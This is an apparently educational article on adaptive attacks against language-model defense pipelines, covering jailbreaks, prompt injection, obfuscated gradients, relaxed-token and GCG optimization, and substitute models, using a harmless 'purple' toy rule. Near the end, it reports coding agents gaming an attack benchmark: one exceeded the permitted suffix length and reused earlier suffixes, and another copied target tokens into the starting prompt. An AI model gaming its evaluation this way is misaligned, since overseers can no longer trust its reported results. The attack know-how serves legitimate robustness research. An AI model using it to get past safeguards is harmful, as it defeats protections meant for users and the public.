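# Adaptive attacks on language model defenses that block gradients

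## Why language model defenses block gradients

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Chatbots and software agents run on such models. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests and to stick to the user's task, and attackers try to undo both. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider attacks the user by planting instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email, and these instructions divert the model from the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually aim at content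 that could harm the public, while injections target a particular person's files, messages or private data. The *trigger* is the text that an attacker adds or changes to defeat a defense.

Developers rarely rely on a language model's training alone to defend it. They also filter its input and output, have a second model reword the user's input, or run the same model twice and compare the results. A *defense pipeline* is the language model together with every filter, rewriter, extra model call and rule between the user's input and the final output.

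The easy way to test a pipeline is to run existing attacks against it. A *static attack* reuses a fixed text from earlier work, while an *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. The two can give very different results for the same defense. Prompt Sandwiching, a defense against injection, repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Nasr and colleagues tested this defense and a similar one by measuring attack success rates, the share of test goals that an attack achieves within a stated number of attempts. The rates were as low as 1% with the static attacks that come with AgentDojo, a simulated environment for models that use tools, but above 95% for both defenses with the team's adaptive search.

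An adaptive attacker needs some way to tell which change to the trigger helps. For image classifiers, the gradient did that job.

### What the gradient did for attacks on images

An image classifier $f$ takes a picture $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label. Its loss $\ell(f(x), c)$ measures how badly it does on the correct label $c$. Everything in between is smooth enough to differentiate, so one can compute the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$: for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises when that value goes up a little. For the 32-by-32 color pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, that makes 3,072 numbers, and a single backward pass through the network yields all of them. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats:

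$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(f(x_k), c)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the picture back to within a permitted distance of the original (commonly 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel), so that a person doesn't notice the change. The method is called projected gradient descent, although this form performs gradient ascent. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) took between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms of this sort, which need little computation, broke image defenses far more effectively than any human could.

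No attack on text has so far been as efficient. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known 2023 attack, uses gradients to choose which tokens, or word fragments, to swap in a suffix. It takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens, about one sentence of gibberish. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of optimization extremely inefficient and close to random search. They give two reasons, both of which apply even to a model with no defense: text is discrete, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Without a definition, attackers can't optimize for harmfulness directly, so they maximize a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens with a phrase of compliance.

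### A toy pipeline, step by step

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, got rid of the trouble with definitions by picking a harmless rule that anyone can check: the model must never output the word "purple". A filter that searches every output for that exact string enforces the rule perfectly, as they point out, so a toy pipeline worth attacking needs a weaker filter. (Real filters are weaker too. No string search finds everything that a developer would call harmful.)

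Take, then, an assistant that answers questions about painting and must not say "purple", and an attacker who wants it to. The attacker's prompt $x$ first goes through an input filter $F_{\text{in}}$, a small classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how likely the prompt is to be fishing for the word and blocks everything above 0.5. A rewriter $R$, itself a language model, paraphrases whatever gets through. A tokenizer $T$ cuts the paraphrase into tokens and replaces each by its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model $M$, which its developer has trained to avoid the word, computes probabilities for the next token, a sampler $S$ draws one, and these two alternate until the answer is done. Last comes an output filter $F_{\text{out}}$, another small classifier with a threshold, which catches the ordinary spelling and misses some odd ones. Whenever either filter blocks, the user gets the same fixed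 refusal. In one line:

$$y = (F_{\text{out}} \circ S \circ M \circ T \circ R \circ F_{\text{in}})(x)$$

The judge is the model or rule that decides whether an attack has succeeded. Here it is a rule that removes spaces and punctuation from $y$, ignores capitalization, and checks whether the six letters appear in a row.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole pipeline with respect to $x$ is the product of the derivatives of its steps. If any step's derivative is zero or undefined, so is the product. Of the six steps, only the model has a derivative that an attacker could use directly.

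Each filter compares a score with a threshold using the function $\mathbf{1}[s > 0.5]$. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. An attacker who lowers a prompt's score from 0.93 to 0.51 therefore sees no change, because both scores lead to a refusal. The underlying score is usually smooth. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the AI company Anthropic in which one of the classifiers is a linear probe. The probe takes the model's internal activations $\psi_t$ at token $t$ and computes $\sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. This formula is differentiable, but the system then compares the result with a threshold to decide whether to run a second classifier that takes more compute. It compares that classifier's score with another threshold and returns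 either an answer or a refusal.

The tokenizer has no derivative because text, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. The model maps each token number to a vector, called its embedding, and anyone who has the weights can compute a gradient with respect to these vectors. But a step along that gradient lands between the vectors of real tokens, so the attacker must then round to a real token. Nasr and colleagues note that this rounding makes such attacks brittle.

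The sampler is hard to differentiate through because its output is random. The same prompt may produce "violet" one time and "a reddish blue" the next, so a derivative through one draw describes only that draw. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the output is then a step function again, with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The rewriter has all these problems because it contains its own tokenizer, model and sampler.

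Finally, in a commercial service the weights stay on the company's servers, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient of the model itself, even though the model is differentiable.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Researchers working on image classifiers had already encountered most of this. They call it *gradient masking* when a defended network has no gradients that help an attacker. Athalye and colleagues coined *obfuscated gradients* for cases where the defense's design makes masking inevitable, and they found three forms.

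*Shattered* gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. *Stochastic* gradients come from randomness at test time, either in the network or in a random transformation of its input, so a single sample misestimates the true gradient. *Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a neural network several times, feeding each output into the next run. This is equivalent to running one extremely deep network, and the product of its many derivatives becomes close to zero or extremely large.

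The steps of a language pipeline sort as follows. The right-hand column gives what remains for somebody who holds all the weights.

| Step | Form of obfuscation | What the weights still yield |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Shattered | The smooth score under the threshold |
| Rewriter | Shattered and stochastic | The probability of any given paraphrase |
| Tokenizer | Shattered | Gradients with respect to embeddings |
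| Model | None | The full gradient, from embeddings to token probabilities |
| Sampler | Stochastic (shattered if it always takes the top token) | The probabilities before the draw |
| Chains of model calls | Vanishing or exploding | Gradients within each call, but no unbroken path across calls |

Vanishing and exploding gradients are the category that fits language model defenses least well. The image defenses in this category passed smooth numerical values from one round to the next. Language model calls pass text to each other, which shatters the gradient before it can vanish, so depth matters only after an attacker replaces that text with a smooth substitute. The scheme also doesn't cover derivatives that exist but are hidden from the attacker, because Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the network and the defense and knew everything except the random draws.

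Some designers of image defenses set out to break gradient descent, and others did it by accident. Language systems can block gradients without anyone intending it, since every language model has a tokenizer and developers normally add filters just to stop bad content.

### Why a missing gradient is not robustness

A pipeline is robust if no input that the attacker may use produces the forbidden output. A zero gradient doesn't establish this, because it describes only the immediate surroundings of one input and defeats only algorithms that rely on the gradient there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), explains that breaking the gradients gives no guarantee, because the adversarial input may still exist and another algorithm could find it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likewise objects that defenses of this type target weaknesses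 in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples. In the toy pipeline, the gradient is zero at a prompt with a score of 0.51, but rewording one phrase may still get the prompt past the filter.

The classic evidence is from 2018, when Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defenses that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access, but seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team replaced non-differentiable steps with a smooth approximation in the backward pass (backward pass differentiable approximation), optimized the average over many draws for random steps (expectation over transformation), and changed variables for very deep ones. These attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. The better of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscation, which trains the classifier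 on adversarial examples generated during training, classified 47% of the attacked images correctly.

Kim and colleagues ran the comparison on three small open language models that they had trained to follow their purple rule, which bans the word "purple". One defense paraphrased every prompt. Another measured each prompt's perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and blocked prompts that looked like gibberish. Against ready-made GCG suffixes, both defenses kept the word out in 99.6% to 100% of cases. The researchers then adapted the attack to each defense. They asked the paraphraser to leave part of the prompt unchanged, and they padded the gibberish with ordinary prose until the prompt's average perplexity looked normal. Paraphrasing then kept the word out in only 10.2%, 17.9% and 37.5% of cases on the three models, and the perplexity filter did so in 0%, 6.7% and 24.2%.

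Neither trick sends a gradient through the paraphraser or the filter, so the experiment shows that a non-differentiable wrapper can be useless against an attacker who works around it. It does not show that an attacker can do without gradients altogether, because the researchers had the weights of the model in the middle and used its gradients to find the suffix. The models were small and the defenses date from 2023, but the pattern has held up on newer ones. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, though the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

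None of this makes filters worthless. Cunningham and colleagues compared two generations of Anthropic's system by paying people to attack them with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older one read prompts and answers separately. Its successor had a classifier that read each answer together with the prompt that produced it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The older system had 13 of these in 695,000 queries, the newer one 2 in 226,000, which is about half the rate. Both systems end in a hard decision, so the attackers lacked a gradient equally in both cases, and the improvement must come from somewhere else, most plausibly from what the classifier reads. (Two events are few, and the classifiers guarded different models, though the researchers doubt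 that this mattered much.)

### What the attacker gets to see

An attacker's method depends on what the system returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and work on filters has added a fourth.

With *full weights*, or white-box access, the attacker can inspect every internal state and compute any gradient that exists. With *scores*, the attacker sends inputs and gets numbers back, such as token probabilities or a filter's confidence. In the toy pipeline, the attacker might learn that a rewording lowered the input filter's score from 0.93 to 0.88. The prompt is still blocked, but the attacker knows that the change helped. With *generated text* alone, the attacker gets no numbers but can still compare answers. An answer that describes the mixture of red and blue without naming it is closer to the goal than a flat refusal, and a person or another language model can grade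 the difference.

The least informative feedback an attacker can get is a single bit, blocked or not blocked. Most changes to a prompt then have no visible effect. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) nevertheless reports automated jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter using one bit per query. The attacks triggered many flags, so the paper recommends that defenders monitor queries in batches.

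A single pipeline can give an attacker different levels of access at different steps. For example, an attacker may have the weights of an openly published filter but see only text from the model behind it. Attackers can sometimes imitate a component they cannot access directly. *STACK* (2025), which attacks pipelines with both input and output filters, describes an earlier attack that used a trained proxy for the classifier because the method needed direct access. By contrast, *STACK* works directly from the one-bit signal.

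An attacker's knowledge of a defense is separate from their access to the model. Security researchers since Kerckhoffs, the nineteenth-century cryptographer, have assumed that the adversary knows how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues do the same. They also assume the attacker has a lot of computing power, because a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker considerably. One of their targets, MELON, runs the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about this mechanism, and in 95% when given a full description of the defense.

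### Propose, score, select, update

Attacks at these levels look very different, but Nasr and colleagues argue that nearly all of them follow the same loop. The attacker *proposes* candidate triggers, *scores* each one, *selects* the promising ones, and *updates* whatever generates the next batch.

On the toy pipeline, an attacker might send ten differently worded questions about mixing paint and get back the input filter's score for each. The attacker keeps the two questions whose answers come closest to the forbidden word or, if the filter blocked all ten, the two with the lowest scores. The attacker then writes ten variations on those two and repeats the process. Fifty rounds take 500 queries. The number of calls an attack may make to the defended system is its *query budget*, and a success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

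Attacks differ in who or what performs each step. In GCG, the gradient with respect to embeddings proposes token swaps, the model's loss scores them, and the best swap goes into the trigger. In attacks based on reinforcement learning, an *attacker model*, which is a language model that writes triggers, makes the proposals and receives a reward for each, and the update changes the attacker model's weights. In an evolutionary search, one language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second criticizes and grades the results, and the update adds the best to a database from which the next round draws. People can also run the loop themselves by typing a prompt, reading the response and revising their approach. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who defeated every challenge. On a subset where the comparison was possible, the automated search succeeded 69% of the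 time and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

Projected gradient descent on an image fits the same description, but the gradient gives such good proposals that one candidate per round is enough, and scoring and selecting hardly matter. Without the gradient, proposals are worse, so the attacker needs many more of them and relies on the score to choose among them. Scoring requires only that better and worse triggers sometimes lead to visibly different results, which is unavoidable in a pipeline that answers some prompts and refuses others. Blocking the gradient therefore mostly raises the number of queries. The size of the increase depends on the level of access, since an attacker who sees a filter's confidence can rank ten failed attempts from best to worst, whereas all ten would tie if the attacker saw only a single bit for each.

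## Approximate gradients through discrete steps

An attacker who has the weights of every component can compute gradients on either side of a non-differentiable step, but not across it. *Backward pass differentiable approximation*, which Athalye and colleagues developed against image defenses, replaces the missing derivative with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly to the step.

### The true step forward, a smooth one back

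Suppose a defense puts a preprocessing step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, for example one that rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels. The attacker runs both forward exactly as the defender would and notes the loss. On the way back, the attacker differentiates $f$ as usual, but at $g$ uses the derivative of a smooth function $h$ that returns nearly the same values as $g$. For an input $\hat{x}$, this gives

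$$\nabla_x\, \ell(f(g(x)))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; J_h(\hat{x})^\top \,\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z))\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$. The factor on the right is exact, and the attacker computes it at $g(\hat{x})$, the input that the classifier really receives. Only $J_h$ is an approximation.

Many preprocessing steps barely change a picture, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then choose $h(x) = x$, whose derivative is 1, and $J_h$ drops out of the formula. This special case is the *straight-through estimator*. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$ and applies it to the unprocessed picture $x$.

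For example, let $g$ return 1 if its input is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The input is 0.4, the attacker wants an output of 1, and the loss is the squared error $(g(x)-1)^2$. The forward pass gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is $2(0-1) = -2$. The chain rule multiplies this by the derivative of the threshold, which is 0 at 0.4, so the gradient is 0 and the attacker has no direction in which to move the input. The straight-through estimator replaces the threshold's derivative with 1, which makes the gradient $-2$. With a step size of 0.1, the input moves to $0.4 - 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.6$, and the output changes to 1.

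The true slope of the loss at 0.4 is 0, not $-2$. The estimate still works because it has the right sign, since the threshold and the identity function both go up from left to right. If the threshold is reversed, so that $g$ returns 1 below 0.5 and 0 above, an input of 0.6 again gives an output of 0, a loss of 1 and an estimate of $-2$. The first step moves the input to 0.8, farther from the threshold, and the next moves it to 1.0. The output stays at 0, so the estimate stays at $-2$ and the input keeps moving the wrong way. An attacker who knows that the threshold is reversed can use $h(x) = 1 - x$. Its derivative is $-1$, so the estimate becomes $+2$ and one step moves the input from 0.6 to 0.4, where the output is 1.

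For the filters in the toy pipeline, $h$ can be the smooth score that each filter compares with its threshold, since the filter blocks when that score is high enough.

If the attacker replaces $g$ by $h$ in both directions, the attack optimizes against a smooth system that nobody has deployed. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against one image defense and many times less effective against another. Suppose, in the example with the original threshold, that the attack needs an output of at least 0.45. With the identity in both directions, it stops at an input of 0.45, where the real step still returns 0. Running the real step forward reveals this failure. Each update is still slightly off, so the attack often needs more updates.

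Designers of later image defenses looked for ways to make the approximation fail. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) used a loop of several rounds to turn each picture into an adversarial example for a second network, then classified the result. Backward pass differentiable approximation still broke the defense when the loop ran for two rounds or fewer. With more than four, it found hardly any adversarial pictures, because the attacker has to approximate the discrete operations in every round and the errors build up. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) targeted the assumption that $g(x) \approx x$. Their preprocessing drops and displaces pixels at random, which moves the picture far from the original while mostly preserving the classifier's answer. The randomness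 is meant to stop the attacker from finding a better $h$. They report attack success rates below 7% after 10,000 attack rounds.

Both results come from the designers' own tests, and designers of such defenses have often been too optimistic. But the two obstacles, long chains of discrete choices and outputs unlike the inputs, also arise when a language model paraphrases a prompt, even if no one planned them.

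### Mixtures of tokens

Tokenization is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it to the text. But an attacker can write a prompt of $L$ tokens as a table $X$ with $L$ rows and one column for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Each row is *one-hot*, with a 1 in the column of its token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies $X$ by its embedding matrix, and this multiplication works for any numbers, not just zeros and ones. The loss therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry of $X$, including those of tokens that are not in the prompt.

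A *relaxed* token is represented by a row of probabilities, say 0.7 for "violet" and 0.3 for "red", and its embedding is the average of the two words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Users can't type a relaxed token, but an attacker with the model's weights can feed one to the model and improve it by gradient descent.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used relaxed tokens to optimize a probability distribution over whole texts. The attacker keeps a table $\Theta$ in which a large entry $\Theta_{ij}$ makes token $j$ likely at position $i$. Drawing tokens from these probabilities is a random and discrete step, so the attack replaces it with the *Gumbel-softmax*:

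$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+\gamma_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+\gamma_{iv})/T\big)}$$

The $\gamma_{ij}$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest $\Theta_{ij}+\gamma_{ij}$ would be an exact random draw, and the formula is a smooth version of that choice. The temperature $T$ controls how smooth it is. Suppose two tokens have equal entries in $\Theta$ and noise values of 0.5 and 0.1. The result is a mixture of about 60% and 40% at $T=1$, and about 98% and 2% at $T=0.1$, which is nearly a real token.

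At each of 100 steps, Guo and colleagues averaged the loss over ten such draws and updated $\Theta$ along the gradient. A low loss on mixtures does not guarantee that a real text will fool the model, so they then sampled up to 100 real texts from the finished distribution and stopped at the first that did. The attack cut the accuracy of text classifiers built on the language models GPT-2, XLM and BERT to below 10% in nearly all cases. BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles, for example, fell from 95.1% to 2.5%.

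Chat models were much harder to attack this way. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced GCG, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output 100 harmful strings word for word. The Gumbel-softmax attack produced none of them. Getting every token of a string right is harder than changing a classifier's output, because a classifier has only a few labels and many different rewordings can switch it from one to another.

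Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, had more success by limiting how mixed the tokens could become. They point out that the Gumbel-softmax doesn't push the underlying distribution to settle on one token, even if each draw is close to a real token. Their attack removes the noise and updates the rows of $X$ directly. After a gradient step, a row is usually no longer a set of probabilities, so the attack corrects it with two projections.

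With a vocabulary of three tokens, the gradient step might move a row to (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). The first projection finds the nearest set of probabilities by subtracting 0.2 from every entry and setting negative results to zero. This gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), which eliminates one token. The second projection limits the Gini index, $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0 for a real token and grows as the row becomes more evenly mixed. The row's index is 0.42. If the limit is 0.32, the projection moves the row to (0.8, 0.2, 0). The attack then rounds every row to its largest entry, computes the loss of the resulting real prompt, and keeps the best real prompt so far. If none of the recent steps has improved on it, the search restarts from that prompt.

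On Vicuna 1.3 7B, with an average of 60 seconds of computing per prompt, projected gradient descent succeeded in 87% of cases, GCG in 83%, and the Gumbel-softmax attack in 40%. The comparison depends on implementation (projected gradient descent ran on 25 prompts in parallel) and on a rough judge that matched text patterns in the replies. Zou and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 4% for the Gumbel-softmax attack on a similar task. Models, prompts and judges differed somewhat between the two studies, but the gap is probably due in good part to tuning, because Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations of the attack.

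### The gap between relaxed and real tokens

Relaxed prompts are far easier to find than real ones. A real token is one choice out of $V$, while a relaxed token has $V-1$ freely adjustable numbers. Training included no mixtures of tokens, so it didn't teach the model to handle half "red" and half "blue" sensibly. The best relaxed prompt may well depend on such mixtures, which are lost when the attacker rounds each one to a single token. For example, an attacker might reach a loss of 0.1 with the half-and-half mixture, but 2.3 with "red" alone and 2.6 with "blue" alone.

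The projections narrow this gap but don't close it. In one run that Geisler and colleagues followed closely, the projections cut the candidates per position from about 65,000 to about 10. Ten candidates at each of 20 positions would still leave $10^{20}$ discrete prompts. The attack sometimes ran for many iterations before any rounded prompt improved on the best one so far.

This makes the lesson from images hard to apply. Projected gradient descent on tokens computes its gradient from a relaxed forward pass, so it replaces the discrete step in both the forward and backward passes, which worked badly on images. It compensates by keeping its token mixtures close to real tokens and checking a real prompt at every step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version closer to the original method. This version samples the model's replies to the real, rounded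 prompt and uses them in a gradient taken at the relaxed prompt. PEZ, an attack from 2023, goes further and always rounds to real tokens before calling the model, which is essentially straight-through estimation. Zou and colleagues did not elicit any exact target strings with PEZ either.

A likely reason is that tokens are spaced farther apart than the brightness levels of a pixel. When a defense rounds a pixel's brightness, the two nearest levels are close together, so a gradient at one is informative about the other. With tokens, many updates in a row may leave the rounded prompt unchanged before one swaps in a token that the gradient gave little information about.

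A second, smaller gap separates tokens from text. An attack on tokens produces a list of token numbers, but a user submits text, which the system may tokenize differently. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the attack chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Such mismatches affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. Evaluators should still compute success rates on the retokenized text, as Guo and colleagues did.

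### Greedy coordinate gradient: ranking swaps

GCG avoids relaxed prompts altogether, because it only ever swaps one real token for another. Suppose position $i$ holds token $a$ and the attacker is considering token $b$. In the one-hot table, the swap lowers $X_{ia}$ from 1 to 0 and raises $X_{ib}$ from 0 to 1, so a first-order approximation of the change in loss is

$$\ell(x_{i \to b}) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial X_{ib}} - \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial X_{ia}}$$

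One backward pass computes these derivatives for every token at every position. The second term is the same for all candidates at a position, so GCG can rank them by the first term alone.

Suppose a prompt about paint contains the word "mixing" with a derivative of 0.2, and the derivatives for "blending" and "stirring" at the same position are $-0.9$ and $-0.4$. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.1 with "blending" and by 0.6 with "stirring". But the formula is a linear approximation, and replacing one token with another is too large a change for it to be reliable. GCG therefore runs the model on each candidate. If "blending" raises the loss by 0.3 and "stirring" lowers it by 0.4, the attack uses "stirring".

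In the standard setup, GCG shortlists the 256 best-ranked tokens for each of 20 positions, which makes 5,120 candidate swaps. It draws 512 of them at random, computes the exact loss of each, and keeps the best. A full run of 500 steps takes 256,000 evaluations, fewer than the 640,000 needed to try every possible swap in a single step with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Zou and colleagues compared four attacks on exact harmful strings, each with 500 steps and 20 tokens to optimize.

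| Attack | Use of the gradient | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax | Moves a distribution over tokens | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | Moves a continuous prompt, rounded before each call | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | Ranks swaps at one position per step | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | Ranks swaps at all positions | 88% | 57% |

AutoPrompt, an older attack, differs from GCG mainly in choosing a position before it looks for swaps. Both attacks run the same number of evaluations per step and compute the same kind of gradient, so the jump from 25% to 88% comes from GCG's wider search. An inaccurate gradient also does less damage when it only ranks candidates. In the example with the reversed threshold, a wrong sign permanently moved the input in the wrong direction. In GCG, a bad ranking wastes some of the 512 evaluations, and the exact losses show which ones.

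### Paraphrasers and mismatched tokenizers

So far, the attacker's tokens have gone straight into the model. If a paraphraser rewrites them first, the condition $g(x) \approx x$ no longer holds. An image filter returns a picture of the same size, so the gradient for the seventh pixel of its output can stand in for the gradient for the seventh pixel of its input. A paraphraser might turn "Which color do I get from mixing red with blue?" into "What do red and blue paint make together?", which keeps the meaning but changes the length, the order and most of the tokens. The seventh token of the output doesn't correspond to any particular token of the input, so the straight-through estimator has no natural definition here.

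Forcing a straight-through gradient through a paraphraser would also mislead the attacker. The paraphraser will probably drop a gibberish suffix. If it does, the suffix has no influence on what the model receives, but the gradient would still assign it the influence it would have had in an unprotected model. It made sense for Kim and colleagues to ask the paraphraser to leave part of the prompt unchanged, because its output then resembled its input where that mattered.

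The general method does allow a different $h$, and an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could try to build one. At each position, the paraphraser computes probabilities for the next token, and the attacker could pass these on to the model as a relaxed token instead of drawing one. However, each token of a paraphrase depends on those before it, so a paraphrase of 30 tokens contains 30 discrete choices in a row, and the attacker has to approximate every one. In the image defense of Xiao and Zheng, more than four rounds were already too many. The comparison is loose, since their rounds were steps of an optimizer, but errors accumulate in the same way. (Training a smooth copy of the whole paraphraser is another possibility.)

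An attacker who has the weights of both an input filter and the model can try adding their gradients to find a suffix that passes the filter and gets the model to comply. As Zou and colleagues note, this works if the two share a tokenizer, because both gradients then have one entry for each token of the same vocabulary. If they don't, the gradients may have different lengths, and entry 5,000 may stand for "paint" in one and a comma in the other. Token positions may also differ, since one tokenizer may keep "purple" whole while the other splits it into "pur" and "ple".

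An attacker who uses real tokens can convert one component's tokens into text and tokenize that text again for the other. Relaxed attacks cannot do this because they use mixtures of tokens, and a mixture of 70% "violet" and 30% "red" does not correspond to any text. Guo and colleagues had this problem even without a filter. They wanted a second language model to keep the attack text fluent, and it had to use the target's tokenizer, so they trained one specially when the target was BERT.

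GCG is less affected because it can rank token swaps using only one component's gradient. It can then compute the exact loss of each candidate text on both components, even if their tokenizers differ, and select by the combined loss. However, the shortlist contains swaps that look promising for the first component, and whether any of them also help with the second is up to chance.

### How reliable are gradient attacks on text?

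Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable and need too much tuning. Small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior abruptly, so methods that use gradients to predict the effect of swapping words can be wrong. The researchers generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

Yet their own gradient attack did well against one defense, RPO, which adds optimized text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. The gradient attack defeated it in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. One would expect gradients to work against RPO because it only adds text, so they pass from the loss back to the attacker's tokens just as they do in an undefended model.

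*Claudini* (2026) suggests that the unreliability comes partly from the algorithms, which could be improved. In the study, coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, had a library of more than 30 published attacks, a fixed computing budget per attack, and a script that measured how well an attack forced a model to produce a given sequence of tokens. In each run, an agent proposed a new algorithm, programmed it, read the results and tried again, about 100 times. The agents wrote only the optimizers that search for triggers, not the triggers themselves.

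One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack appended 30 tokens to a harmful query about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and succeeded if the model classified the query as safe. On 40 queries that the agent had not used, the best published method, which is derived from GCG, succeeded in 48% of cases. The best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded in 75% and 80%. The published methods had reached a lower loss than the new ones on the query used for development, but this did not carry over to other queries.

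In another experiment, the agent developed algorithms that forced three small models to output random tokens. *Claudini* then applied them, without further adjustment, to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The goal was to make the model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%.

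These are large gains, but the agents mostly got them by recombining known methods and adjusting their settings. Claude's best loss was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 in an otherwise similar run that started with only GCG.

The best algorithm for random tokens builds on ADC, a relaxation that starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually forces them toward real ones. The agent also tried ADC with a straight-through estimator, which ended with a loss of 11.9, against 0.116 for the best version. It tried that variant only once but tuned the best version over 46 rounds, so this is weak evidence against the estimator, though it is consistent with PEZ's poor results. Against the safeguard model, the best algorithms were descendants of GCG that swap real tokens. Neither approach is better everywhere. Ordinary GCG and projected gradient descent had nearly the same average loss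 across five models at equal compute, 4.43 and 4.44 respectively.

Gradients clearly helped in this test. Four published methods that don't use them had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7. However, random tokens put such methods at a disadvantage because there is no meaning to exploit, and *Claudini* cautions that a method that ranks poorly here is not necessarily weak. The new algorithms also worked better on some models than others. The one with a loss of 0.27 on Qwen-2.5-7B had a loss of 4.49 on Llama-2-7B, slightly worse than ordinary GCG.

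*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by such agents. Evaluators who adopt this proposal need test cases that the agent cannot access. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it began lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted size and starting each attack from the previous attack's best suffix. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attacks were no better on unseen queries. GPT-5.5, running in a different coding tool, found within eight attempts that it could copy the target tokens into the starting prompt.

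These results are consistent with the advice of Nasr and colleagues about complete pipelines, because in both experiments the attacker had the weights of a single model, and no paraphraser or second tokenizer interrupted the gradient. Even against Meta-SecAlign, attackers did not need gradients. The evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues defeated it in 96% of cases on AgentDojo, where the attacker must get the model to take an action rather than print one word.

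## Substitute models for hidden components

An attacker who lacks a component's weights can take gradients from a *substitute model*, which the attacker fully controls and uses in place of the hidden component. For example, if the toy pipeline's input filter is hidden, the attacker can download an open filter with a similar purpose, optimize a question about mixing paint until that filter lets it through, and then try the question on the real pipeline.

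In *pure transfer*, the target receives only the finished trigger. An attacker who can't find a suitable open model may train a substitute on the target's answers to many prompts. The attacker can also keep querying the target during the search and use the substitute only to rank a large batch of candidates. The attacker then scores the top few on the target.

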